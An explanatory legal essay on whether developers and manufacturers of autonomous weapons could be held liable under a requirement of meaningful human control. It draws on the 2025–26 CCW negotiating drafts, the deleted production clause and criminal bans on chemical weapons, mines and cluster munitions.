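# Liability of developers and manufacturers of autonomous weapons under a requirement of meaningful human control

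## What meaningful human control requires, and who makes an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Many states want an international rule that keeps such weapons under meaningful human control, which means control good enough for people to direct the effects of a weapon or attack and answer for them. Most of the debate about this rule concerns the soldiers who use the weapons. It is less clear whether the rule would make programmers, component suppliers or manufacturers answer for a weapon that nobody could properly control, and whether they could be made to answer before it has hurt anyone.

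Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, give the example of a drone that loiters over a battlefield, identifies targets with an algorithm and fires a missile at them. Humans take part only in designing the system and deciding to send it to a particular theatre of war. A weapon of roughly this kind, Israel's Harpy, was already in service when the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) published *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014). The Harpy is a munition that circles in search of enemy radars, and it needed no human approval of the specific target.

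There is no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon. The one above follows the Pentagon's, which covers weapons that "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) contrasts these "out of the loop" weapons with two other kinds. With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, as many guided missiles do. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects its own targets while an operator watches and can halt it. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to diplomats from the campaigners Human Rights Watch and IHRC, uses a narrower definition. It defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without meaningful human control, so every such weapon fails the requirement by definition.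 The Pentagon's definition is more useful for questions of liability because it leaves open whether people could control a given weapon. For example, a ship's anti-missile gun selects its own targets, but its crew can switch it off, and few people have objected to it.

### Where the phrase came from, and how people read it

In March 2013 a British minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems "will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence's own doctrine was looser. A 2011 note described it as "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors, and treated the second as entirely legal if the system properly assessed the rules of war. The British NGO Article 36 pointed out the mismatch in *Killer Robots* (2013), a few weeks after the minister spoke. It argued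 that some human always sets the parameters of a mission, and that this alone is clearly not enough.

Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over each individual attack. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, why the system has proposed a particular object as a target, and the effects the weapon will have there. A person must start the attack with a positive action. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several target objects, but control stops being meaningful once the weapon moves through a series of attacks that each need fresh human thought.

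UNIDIR credits the NGO with coining the phrase, but Amoroso and Tamburrini's 2019 report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, cites an earlier use by a writer on robotic warfare in 2001–02. States began to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, and many welcomed the idea at that first meeting. Its vagueness helped it spread, since governments that disagreed about almost everything else could all endorse it. But Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, warned that without a clear definition it might be no more than a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Ten years later, Shany and Shereshevsky still described consensus in the Group of Governmental Experts, the body of CCW states that drafts possible rules,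 as elusive.

Part of the trouble is that people soon dropped the words "over individual attacks". Some now speak of control over the whole weapon system, others of control over its critical functions (acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking a target). Still others hold that good design can provide the control, so no human needs to approve each target if the weapon works reliably and predictably. The Dutch government has taken the related view that commanders exercise control when they plan the mission. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this for a fixed target located in advance, but reject it for a weapon that searches for targets over a long period, because conditions may have changed between the commander's approval of the launch and the strike.

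The choice between these readings affects what is expected of makers, meaning everyone who helps to create the weapon. If control means a human decision on each attack, most of the burden falls on the user, and the maker's task is to provide information the user can act on and a working switch. If reliable design counts as control, the designer is one of the people exercising it, and a careless design is already a failure of control.

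People also disagree about whether the requirement adds anything to the law. Horowitz and Scharre describe one school that sees it only as a principle for designing and using weapons, which helps armies comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Another school treats it as a new and separate rule, so a weapon could satisfy every existing rule and still be illegal. A maker could do wrong by building a weapon that hit only lawful targets if the second view is right, but not if the first is.

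The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" to "meaningful human control". The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which sets Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise these levels of judgment. The Congressional Research Service explains that judgment here means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, rather than manual control of it. The appropriate level varies with the weapon and the setting. The policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

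The American standard is weaker but more explicit about makers. Its clause on judgement governs how weapons "will be designed", and the U.S. Department of Defense separately lists the duty of care on those who authorize, direct or operate them. Testers must establish that a weapon completes its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, and that it otherwise breaks off or prompts the operator for input. If machine learning changes how the system operates, it must be tested again. All this is internal policy, however, not criminal law.

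The directive may also change. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president ordered the department to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The department does not appear to have published a new text. A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about any revision that would shorten testing or reduce human judgement. The Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

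### What control depends on

Most accounts of meaningful human control require similar things, though they word them differently. The first is knowledge of the weapon, because a commander who does not understand what it does, or what else is in the target area, cannot judge whether it suits the attack. This knowledge may come through machines. Horowitz and Scharre think a fighter pilot has meaningful control even when firing at an enemy beyond visual range, with seconds to decide and only sensors and computers to rely on.

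Predictability is harder to achieve. UNIDIR observed that a system that behaves as expected at sea may not do so in a city, and that behaviour a programmer can foresee may still surprise a commander. Even a predictable action can have a surprising result in a particular environment.

Limits on where and when a weapon can operate make such surprises less likely. As early as 1907, the Hague Convention restricted how long unanchored sea mines could stay active. UNIDIR doubted that limits would be enough by themselves, since armies have always used weapons in ways their designers did not intend, and an operator could reactivate a weapon each time its period ran out.

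The ability to intervene is the most disputed condition. Amoroso and Tamburrini rank human control on five levels, from most to least. On the first, a human selects the target and starts the attack. On the second, a program suggests targets and a human chooses among them. On the third, the program selects the target and a human must approve it. On the fourth, the program selects and attacks while a human supervises and can veto the attack. On the fifth, the program does everything after activation. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the first two levels the default and allow the lower ones only as exceptions that states had agreed on. A veto might suffice for a system such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. They consider the fifth level incompatible with meaningful human control, a position the Pentagon does not share.

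All of these conditions depend on work done long before the launch. A commander can know only what the manufacturer has disclosed and what the screen displays, and can use a time limit or an abort command only if somebody built it. Horowitz and Scharre therefore count design, testing and operator training as a component of control, alongside informed decisions by the user. Amoroso and Tamburrini go further and argue that operators must be able to understand the information the machine has processed and get an explanation of why it proposes an attack. Deep neural networks, the layered learning systems behind much modern image recognition, mostly could not provide this in 2019. They conclude that a weapon without this capability is incompatible with meaningful human control, which would rule out some weapons because of their design, however careful the commander is.

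Why insist on human control at all, if a machine might one day aim better than a soldier? Amoroso and Tamburrini give it three purposes:

- It is a fail-safe, which stops a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or into excessive harm to them.
- It secures accountability, by preserving the legal conditions for holding somebody responsible when the weapon breaks international law.
- It preserves moral agency: a person, and not a machine, takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy soldiers.

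Bad design can defeat the fail-safe and make it hard to hold anyone accountable. The concern about moral agency applies even to a weapon that works perfectly.

### The people in the chain

Many people shape what an autonomous weapon eventually does. In a typical case their decisions look like this:

| Person | What the person decides |
|---|---|
| Data labeller | Which objects in the training images count as a tank, a soldier or a civilian |
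| Programmer or model developer | How the software learns, how certain it must be before it fires, and what it does when it is unsure |
| Component supplier | Which sensors, chips or radio links to sell, and to whom |
| Manufacturer | How to combine the parts, which tests to run, which warnings and controls to include, and whether to sell |
| State weapons reviewer | Whether the weapon may lawfully enter service, and with what restrictions |
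| Commander | Whether to employ the weapon, against what, where and for how long |
| Operator | When to launch it, and whether to stop it if the design allows |

Everyone down to the manufacturer is a maker, and the commander and the operator are users. The reviewer, a state official, stands between the two groups. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service notes, three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it reaches the forces. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need". Britain also reviews new weapons, but in 2013 Article 36 complained that it did not share the results.

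The labeller and the programmer in this chain know the training data but don't know which street the weapon will fly over. The commander knows that, but has probably never seen the data.

These people can be responsible in different senses. Criminal responsibility leads to punishment and normally requires a mental element (intent, knowledge or recklessness). It can extend to an accomplice, who helps another person commit the crime. Civil responsibility means a court can order a person or company to compensate the injured, often for carelessness or a defective product, without finding that anyone committed a crime. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, whatever the courts decide. State responsibility is a state's duty under international law to answer for and repair its own breaches, and it falls on the state, not on individual officials or engineers.

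A responsibility gap is a situation in which a machine causes a wrong and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. Horowitz and Scharre imagine a lawful weapon that malfunctions and strikes the wrong target. Humans developed, tested, manufactured and deployed it, but the person in charge never chose that target. Amoroso and Tamburrini explain that a prosecution might fail because each person in the chain can point to a limited role, the system's complexity or its unpredictable behaviour in battle, and all of them may lack the mental element of the crime. The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised the problem in 2007, and whether it is unavoidable remains contested. The answer may depend on the kind of responsibility, since a death for which no one is criminally liable may still support a lawsuit against the manufacturer or a claim against the state.

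### From a rule on use to a rule on development

Suppose states adopt a rule that nobody may carry out an attack without meaningful human control. The rule would bind the people who use a weapon. A commander who launches an uncontrollable drone into a town would break it, but the engineer who wrote the drone's software would not, because the engineer has not carried out an attack. The engineer might still be liable as an accomplice or under ordinary civil law, but a prosecutor or claimant would then have to connect the engineer's work on the software to a particular attack.

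If the rule also forbids anyone to develop or produce a weapon that users cannot keep under such control, makers can break it at the design stage. Proving a breach then requires neither a victim nor tracing a death back through the commander and the manufacturer to a line of code. Campaigners wanted this kind of ban from the start. Article 36's 2013 statement, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*, reports the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' call for a ban on development, production and use, through a treaty and national laws. The drafts now before states differ on how far they follow that call.

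A breach at the design stage is easiest to show when no realistic use of the weapon would be controllable, or when the maker has left out something every use requires, such as a way to limit the duration of an attack. Many weapons will be harder to judge. A drone may be controllable for ten minutes over open sea but not for a day over a city, and its maker can reply that the fault lay with whoever sent it to the city. A rule on development therefore has to specify which uses a design will be judged against.

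Whether a maker is liable for even a clear breach depends on whom the rule binds and how it is enforced. A treaty ordinarily binds states, so a treaty ban on development restricts what a government may do or permit. It applies to private companies and programmers through national law, such as a criminal statute or a licensing scheme. By 2013, for example, the British government had said that it did not intend to develop weapons that operate without human intervention and that its defence research programme did not fund fully autonomous ones. Those statements concerned the government's own conduct. Article 36 asked ministers to tell arms companies that such weapons were incompatible with UK policy and should not be developed, and it saw changes in national law as the basis for stopping British companies from financing, developing or selling them.

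## The draft rules in Geneva and what they ask of makers

On the night of 4 September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report on autonomous weapons by consensus, with none of the CCW's 128 member states blocking it. The report contains a "set of elements" for a possible international instrument. The Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the work had taken 30 days of formal meetings over three years, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting. The Group did not decide whether the instrument would be a treaty, so the elements bind nobody yet. But the drafts, and the cuts states made to them in the last week, show how far governments were willing to regulate the people who build the weapons.

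### The clauses

The Group negotiated over lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) on the basis of a "rolling text", which the chair kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered any combination of weapons and other technology that could identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This included systems for which a human had set the target's parameters.

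According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record just before the adoption how states should read the definition. It depends on what a system can do, and the Group had declined to make it depend on the purpose of the design or the system's primary function. A manufacturer could not avoid the definition by selling a drone as a supervised weapon that merely has an autonomous mode. The definition also applies if soldiers give the weapon a class of targets and it selects which objects in that class to attack.

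The main duties in the December draft were these:

| Subject | What the draft asked for | Who had the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful weapons | No use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that nobody could use lawfully | Anyone using them |
| Unpredictable effects | No use where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires in the circumstances | Anyone using them |
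| Production and transfer | No manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling or transfer of weapons that nobody could use lawfully | States |
| Control | Limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements; no significant change of mission parameters by the system itself; timely deactivation or self-destruction | States |
| Design | Attention to all these rules in design, development and use | Not specified |
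| Life cycle | Legal reviews, realistic testing, training, and measures against bias in data sets | States |
| Accountability | Responsibility of states, warring parties and individuals for their own decisions; prevention and suppression of violations | States, warring parties and individuals |

Much of this is work that only a maker can do. An operator cannot add a self-destruct mechanism to a finished munition or remove the bias from a data set that somebody else labelled. The draft nevertheless placed these duties on states, and mostly worded them as "should". A government could meet them by writing them into its purchase contracts, but a company that ignored them would then breach only the contract, not an international rule.

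Only the clause on production would have banned making a weapon, and it was narrow. It would have allowed a drone that is controllable over open sea but not over a city, because that drone has a lawful use. The clause covered manufacture but not development, so it might have missed a company that only trained the targeting software. It would also have let states keep, acquire or transfer a few banned weapons for training or to develop countermeasures.

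The accountability clause came closer to naming engineers. Under it, individuals remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons, and states should consider this across the weapon's life cycle. This wording covers an engineer who decides to release an untested targeting model. But the clause made people responsible "in accordance with applicable international law", so the engineer would be responsible only if some other rule, such as the law on war crimes, already applied.

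This clause builds on the eleven guiding principles that CCW states adopted in 2019. One of them is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Another calls for accountability for developing such weapons as well as for deploying and using them. The principles are not binding and do not mention companies. The one about machines prevents a commander or a manufacturer from blaming the software, but it doesn't settle which of the two should bear the blame. It is also one of the few points on which nearly everyone agrees. *Box V* (2026), a statement by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, welcomed the fact that it was still in the draft in March.

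### Design as a form of control

The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", not meaningful human control. Some governments found even this too demanding, and in the last week the chair proposed reversing the order to "control and human judgement". According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), one of several machine-made transcripts of the session, Israel supported the change because the old phrase might suggest that a human must keep controlling the system while it operates. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement when they design the system, set its operating parameters, plan the mission and decide whether to activate it. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where a threat may be seconds away and no human could usefully intervene.

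The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, partly agreed. It told the same meeting that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. But it also said that the listed measures were a minimum and that states must not treat them as optional. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations.

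Israel's argument implies that designers also exercise control, which would be a good reason to give them their own duties, but the Group chose not to.

### How the production clause was lost

On 2 September Türkiye asked the Group to delete the clause on manufacture, by then paragraph 34 of the draft. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate argued that the paragraph created a new obligation rather than restating an existing rule, with direct consequences for defence planning, procurement and industrial policy. International humanitarian law governs the use of weapons in armed conflict. Blanket bans on making or stockpiling them exist only where states have negotiated a treaty for that purpose, as they did for chemical and biological weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

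The chair removed the paragraph the next morning. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. He added that the matter could return in negotiations on a future instrument. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the deletion. The Philippines and New Zealand also expressed regret that afternoon, and Chile and Cuba voiced concern, according to another United Nations transcript. Cuba said that most of those in the room had supported the paragraph, and New Zealand thought the Group could still have found less prescriptive wording. But none of the seven states made restoring the paragraph a condition of accepting the text.

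Türkiye was right that no general rule forbids the production of every weapon that would be unlawful to use. But that describes current law, and the Group's task was to draft elements for an instrument that might change it. The clause would also have imposed little practical burden, since it covered only weapons that no army could lawfully fire. Its deletion matters more as a sign that some governments oppose any international rules on their arms industries, even for such weapons.

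Russia and the United States also wanted to delete the clause on design. Russia considered it superfluous because another paragraph already covered legal reviews during development. The United States objected that it was unclear what the clause asked states to do, and that telling them to take rules "into account" weakened rules that were binding. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted version contains no references to design and development, and names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. The adopted version still requires governments to conduct legal reviews and retains other measures at various stages of a weapon's life.

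### Predictability and a record of what happened

The draft also dropped the July version's requirement that the weapon's functions be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and this cut may matter more in practice. Pakistan told the Group why each of these words was needed. A commander cannot judge in advance whether an attack will be lawful unless the system's behaviour is predictable, and that judgement is worth little if the system does not reliably behave the same way. After the attack, investigators cannot establish who was responsible unless they can trace what the system did and explain why.

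The objections were partly technical. Russia complained that nobody had defined the terms or shown how to apply them, though it offered to work on definitions. Türkiye said that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn, and asked the chair to restore the word "adequately" before "predictable and reliable". The United States denied that the law contains any abstract requirement to understand a weapon, and wanted to link testing to the existing rules on attacks. These are reasonable complaints about the drafting, and restoring one word could have resolved Türkiye's. But according to Human Rights Watch, all four concepts were removed. By the chair's account, the draft still requires that people can understand the use of the weapon and its anticipated effects.

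Manufacturers decide whether a drone logs what its sensors detected and why it chose a target, so they gain most if no rule requires a log. Investigators and courts then have to work with whatever the manufacturer happened to record. Türkiye's delegate asked for softer wording on accountability, saying that the law on individual responsibility was "not fully settled" where a system attacks without human intervention. The chair replied that this difficulty was exactly why the draft included traceability, predictability and reliability.

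### What the Red Cross and campaigners asked for

The ICRC wanted to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon outright. The first is unpredictable weapons, which ICRC (2026) defines as those "whose functioning and effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained". The second is weapons designed or used to attack people. According to Al-Monitor (2026), an ICRC official stressed in August that the organization was not seeking to ban all autonomous weapons. The ICRC argues that some of the most effective bans came before armies had widely developed and used the weapon, and cites the 1868 declaration on exploding bullets and the later CCW protocol on blinding lasers.

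The ICRC's proposed wording treats makers of weapons triggered by a person's presence differently from makers of unpredictable weapons. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would have made it unlawful "to develop and use" the first kind. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not endanger civilians, the wounded and soldiers trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire the weapons once they existed, which a ban on use in war would do little to prevent. For unpredictable weapons, the working paper relied on the draft's ban on use, read together with the requirement of predictability. States later removed that requirement, which was the part that concerned how engineers build the weapon.

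The ICRC's third proposal was to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning and be full of civilians by the afternoon. A developer could build this restriction into the software fairly easily, because it limits the list of objects the system learns to attack.

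Human Rights Watch has long asked for a broader rule that bans developing and producing fully autonomous weapons as well as using them. A company would violate the ban as soon as it built a weapon that met the group's definition. This is the clearest available rule against uncontrollable design, though it doesn't settle which uses a design would be judged against. Despite the cuts, Human Rights Watch accepted the September report as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

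### Does any of it reach a company?

In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, the international lawyer Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) complains that the report "assigns no responsibility to the tech companies building these systems", although they guard their commercial secrets closely. He is particularly worried about drones that lose contact with their operators because of jamming, as may have happened in the attack that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. Once contact is lost, liability can depend only on what people did before the launch. The operators chose a category of target and never saw the object the drone would strike. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so he expects that a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably, with nobody watching, would probably escape prosecution. He wants enforceable duties for states that field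 unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them.

His example supports the case for including makers. If everything depends on decisions made before the launch, the developer makes many of them, such as what the drone should do when the radio link fails.

The best defence of the draft rules for not addressing software firms directly is that a treaty reaches companies through the national laws that states pass to carry it out. The December draft contained a suitable provision, under which states "must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations" by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction.

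But this reply works only if there is a violation for national law to suppress. A government can comply with a ban on use alone by controlling its own soldiers, whereas a ban on manufacture would also require it to control its factories and software firms. Castellanos-Jankiewicz is therefore right about the result, but the deletion of paragraph 34 contributed more to it than the lack of a clause on companies, because the deletion removed the prohibition that governments would have had to enforce against makers.

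Some governments also resisted the duty to enforce. The United States said the provision misstated existing obligations and wanted "should" in place of "must". Türkiye wanted to limit the duty to a state's own territory. On the last evening, Türkiye also put on record its understanding that the report does not restrict legitimate research, development and industrial activity, or require anyone to share source code or training data. That reading does not bind other states, but it suggests how a manufacturer's home government might respond to an investigator who asked for a drone's training data.

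### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report then went to the CCW's Review Conference. Campaigners had hoped that states would agree there to negotiate a treaty, but on 21 November the conference instead gave the Group a mandate to elaborate an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, according to the legal news site Jurist. States will not decide until the drafting is finished whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference defended the result as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted.

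In September Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of opening negotiations on a binding instrument, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The second figure is higher partly because being open to negotiations is a weaker commitment than favouring them. The CCW works by consensus, so neither majority could decide the matter.

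Jurist attributes the failure to major military powers, including the United States and Russia. In September, Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that Russia saw no convincing argument for additional preventive restrictions or bans. In Russia's view, these weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its own methods.

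Türkiye, which Jurist does not mention, was at least as explicit. It said in September that the Group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument or the basis for one. Its delegate preferred a framework that records where states agree.

The American position is less clear-cut. According to Jurist, the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. In September its delegates had mostly raised legal objections, saying that several paragraphs misstated existing rules or went beyond the scope of the CCW. But they also called the revised draft, which had just dropped the production clause, robust enough to move the discussion forward. China took a middle position and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

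Austria had warned before the conference that another round of deliberation would not settle the questions left open in September. The new mandate goes somewhat further than deliberation, because it requires the Group to produce an instrument. Brazil expects future work to resolve the question of manufacture, and the chair left that possibility open. However, the states that objected to the clause in a non-binding report can also block it in a treaty. Makers are unlikely to face a production ban under the CCW before the end of 2028, if they ever do.

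## Treaties that make it a crime to build a banned weapon

Building a chemical weapon is already illegal in most of the world, and so is building an anti-personnel mine or a cluster munition in the many countries that have joined the treaties against them. The treaties banning these weapons require each member state to pass laws against engineers and companies under its jurisdiction that make them. An engineer in one of these countries can go to prison for designing such a weapon, even if nobody ever uses it.

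### From the treaty to the engineer

The fullest example is the 1993 *Chemical Weapons Convention*, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees and publishes. In Article I, each state undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop or produce chemical weapons, so the ban applies in peacetime too. Each state also undertakes not to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do what the treaty forbids.

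The OPCW's *Article VII* requires each state to "prohibit natural and legal persons" (people and companies) on its territory from doing anything that the treaty forbids the state itself to do. The measures must include "enacting penal legislation", and the criminal law must also apply to the state's nationals abroad. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Ausführungsgesetz zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen* (1994) records that the German government, when it put its implementing bill to parliament that April, explained that Article VII obliged Germany to create criminal provisions.

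States may punish companies with either criminal or administrative sanctions, according to an OPCW paper on penal legislation. That suits countries such as Germany, where only individuals can commit crimes and companies pay administrative fines.

Britain implemented the treaty through the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, which makes it a crime to use, develop, produce, possess or take part in transferring a chemical weapon. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The same maximum applies to anyone who constructs premises or installs equipment intending to produce chemical weapons, so a person can commit a crime before any weapon exists. The Act also covers what British nationals and companies do abroad, though the treaty requires this only for nationals.

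When a company commits the offence, a director, manager or similar officer is also guilty if they consented to it or connived at it, or if it is "attributable to any neglect" on their part. A director who never asked what a workshop was building could therefore face the same charge as the engineer who worked there.

Germany covers chemical weapons, mines and cluster munitions in one statute, the War Weapons Control Act, which is available in English as Respectus' *KrWaffKontrG*. Developing or manufacturing a chemical weapon normally carries at least two years in prison, and developing or manufacturing a mine or cluster munition carries one to five years. A developer who was only negligent can still be punished, with a fine or up to three years in prison. The Act applies to Germans abroad regardless of local law.

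The German Act also punishes people who intentionally or recklessly promote someone else's weapons work. In a 2010 report to the United Nations, Germany explained that the equivalent rule on biological weapons covers any supportive action, such as supplying components or know-how. On that reading, a component supplier or a consultant could commit the crime without seeing the finished weapon.

The American statute, GovInfo's *§ 229. Prohibited activities*, requires that the person acted "knowingly" and allows a prison sentence of any length. It also lets the government seek a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for each violation. To obtain the civil penalty, the government only has to show that a violation is more likely than not, a lower standard than in a criminal trial.

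Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) notes that the treaties on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), like the chemical treaty, ban development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use, as well as helping anyone do these things. Article 9 of each treaty requires member states to prevent and suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction, through measures that include penal sanctions. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, so neither prohibits their manufacturers from making these weapons.

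The closest precedent under the CCW, the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, is weaker because it bans their use and transfer but not their development or production.

### How often makers go to court

No one seems to have published a count of the makers whom states have prosecuted under these laws. The best-known American case arose from a personal dispute, not the arms industry. Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of a woman who had had an affair with Bond's husband, and federal prosecutors charged her under the chemical weapons statute. In *Brief for the United States*, Verrilli, Carlin and colleagues defended the prosecution before the Supreme Court, which ruled in 2014 that the statute did not cover such a local crime.

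The British government reports to Parliament every year on how its Act is working. The latest, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), describes routine administration and gives no figure for prosecutions, though that doesn't prove there were none. Officials collect information from about 350 organisations a year. In 2025 the OPCW inspected five British sites, and the government licensed 11 organisations to handle the most tightly controlled chemicals, two of which were allowed to produce them.

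A lack of prosecutions could mean that the ban works, that breaches go undetected, or that almost nobody wants to make the weapons any more. The last is probably a large part of the explanation, because a British company has no lawful customer for a nerve-agent shell. Courts have convicted suppliers of helping others to commit war crimes, but those cases depended on crimes already committed against victims.

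A ban on uncontrollable autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce, because the maker might be building them for its own government. In England and Wales, prosecuting someone for developing a chemical weapon requires the consent of the Attorney General, who is a member of the government. This hardly matters while the government does not want chemical weapons. If a similar law covered autonomous weapons, the Attorney General might have to consent to prosecuting a company for building what the defence ministry had ordered. The British Act also exempts the Crown from criminal liability, although a court can declare the Crown's conduct unlawful and officials can still be prosecuted.

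### The purpose test

The treaty banning chemical weapons defines many of them by their purpose, because industry needs many poisons and a ban could not simply list them. *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, published by the OPCW, gives the example of chlorine, which factories around the world use and which has also been used as a weapon in recent years. Under the definition, as the OPCW gives it, toxic chemicals are weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", provided that their "types and quantities" are consistent with those purposes. A lawful drum of chlorine at a waterworks therefore becomes a chemical weapon if its owner plans to release the gas on a battlefield.

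The British Act permits peaceful uses, protection against toxic chemicals, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on poisoning people or animals. The types and quantities of chemicals matter because courts cannot observe intent directly. A laboratory that tests gas masks may have a good reason to keep a few grams of nerve agent, but not several tonnes.

A similar test might work for dual-use software, since export controls already use something close to it. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, governments can control AI models as software if the models are "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using a controlled item. Governments can also control unlisted software because of who will use it or what it will be used for.

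The word "modified" helps cover software adapted from other uses. If a company retrains a freely available image-recognition model on thermal images of armoured vehicles and connects it to a drone's firing mechanism, the company has made weapons software, even if the original developer intended the model for sorting photographs.

*The dilemma of dual-use AI*, from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, observes that civilian developers know their products might have military uses but do not design for them. This makes misuse harder for arms controllers to anticipate. Under a purpose test, the original developer would also usually be innocent as a result. That seems fair, unless the developer learned about the drone and kept helping.

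Quantities would be weak evidence, since the same model can run on one drone or ten thousand. Prosecutors would have to rely on the training images, the list of objects the model recognises, the contract and the code that links the model to the weapon. These can show the purpose more directly than a stock of chemicals can, but they are easier to hide or delete. OPCW inspectors can take samples at a chemical plant, as they did at one British site in 2025. Software companies are not subject to any comparable system of inspections.

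The more serious difficulty is that a purpose test could separate weapons software from civilian software, but a different test would be needed to determine which weapons are illegal. Poisoning soldiers is itself a forbidden purpose, so prosecutors who prove that purpose have proved most of their case. Destroying an enemy tank, however, is a lawful purpose, and a developer who wants only lawful attacks on tanks can still build a weapon that nobody can control.

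### Two engineers

A country could adapt the British Act to autonomous weapons by making it a crime to develop or produce an autonomous weapon, or software specially designed or modified for one, if users could not anticipate, direct and limit the weapon's effects. This test would apply to the uses that the maker intends or can reasonably foresee.

The mental element of the imagined statute could come from Britain's law on nuclear weapons. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005) makes it a crime to help another person make a nuclear weapon "knowing or having reason to believe" that one's act has that effect. Under the imagined statute, makers would be guilty if they knew, or had reason to believe, that users would be unable to control the weapon.

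An engineer who designs an artillery shell for nerve agent could be charged under the existing British Act, while one who trains a targeting model could be charged under the imagined statute.

| | Nerve-agent shell | Targeting model |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | The engineer helped to develop the shell | The engineer trained or adapted the model for an autonomous weapon |
| Why the weapon is illegal | Its design is meant to kill or harm people by releasing a toxic chemical | Users could not anticipate, direct and limit its effects in its intended or foreseeable uses |
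| Mental element | The engineer did not intend the shell only for permitted purposes | The engineer knew, or had reason to believe, that the weapon would be beyond control in those uses |
| Likely evidence | Drawings, orders, filling equipment | Specifications, contracts, training data, test results, internal warnings |
| Not needed | An attack or a victim | An attack or a victim |

The shell is the easier case because a shell with a sealed cavity for liquid and a small charge to scatter the contents has few innocent uses. The engineer might say the design was for testing protective suits, but an order for 10,000 shells would make that hard to believe. The drawings and the order would be strong evidence of both what the shell was and what the engineer intended.

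The targeting model alone is much weaker evidence. If it runs on a drone that needs an operator's approval before each strike, the statute doesn't apply, because the drone is not an autonomous weapon. The same model might be illegal on a drone that fires without approval. The prosecutor therefore has to prove facts about the whole weapon, including its time limits, its abort command and what it does when it loses contact, and must also show that the engineer knew enough about them to have reason to believe the weapon would be uncontrollable.

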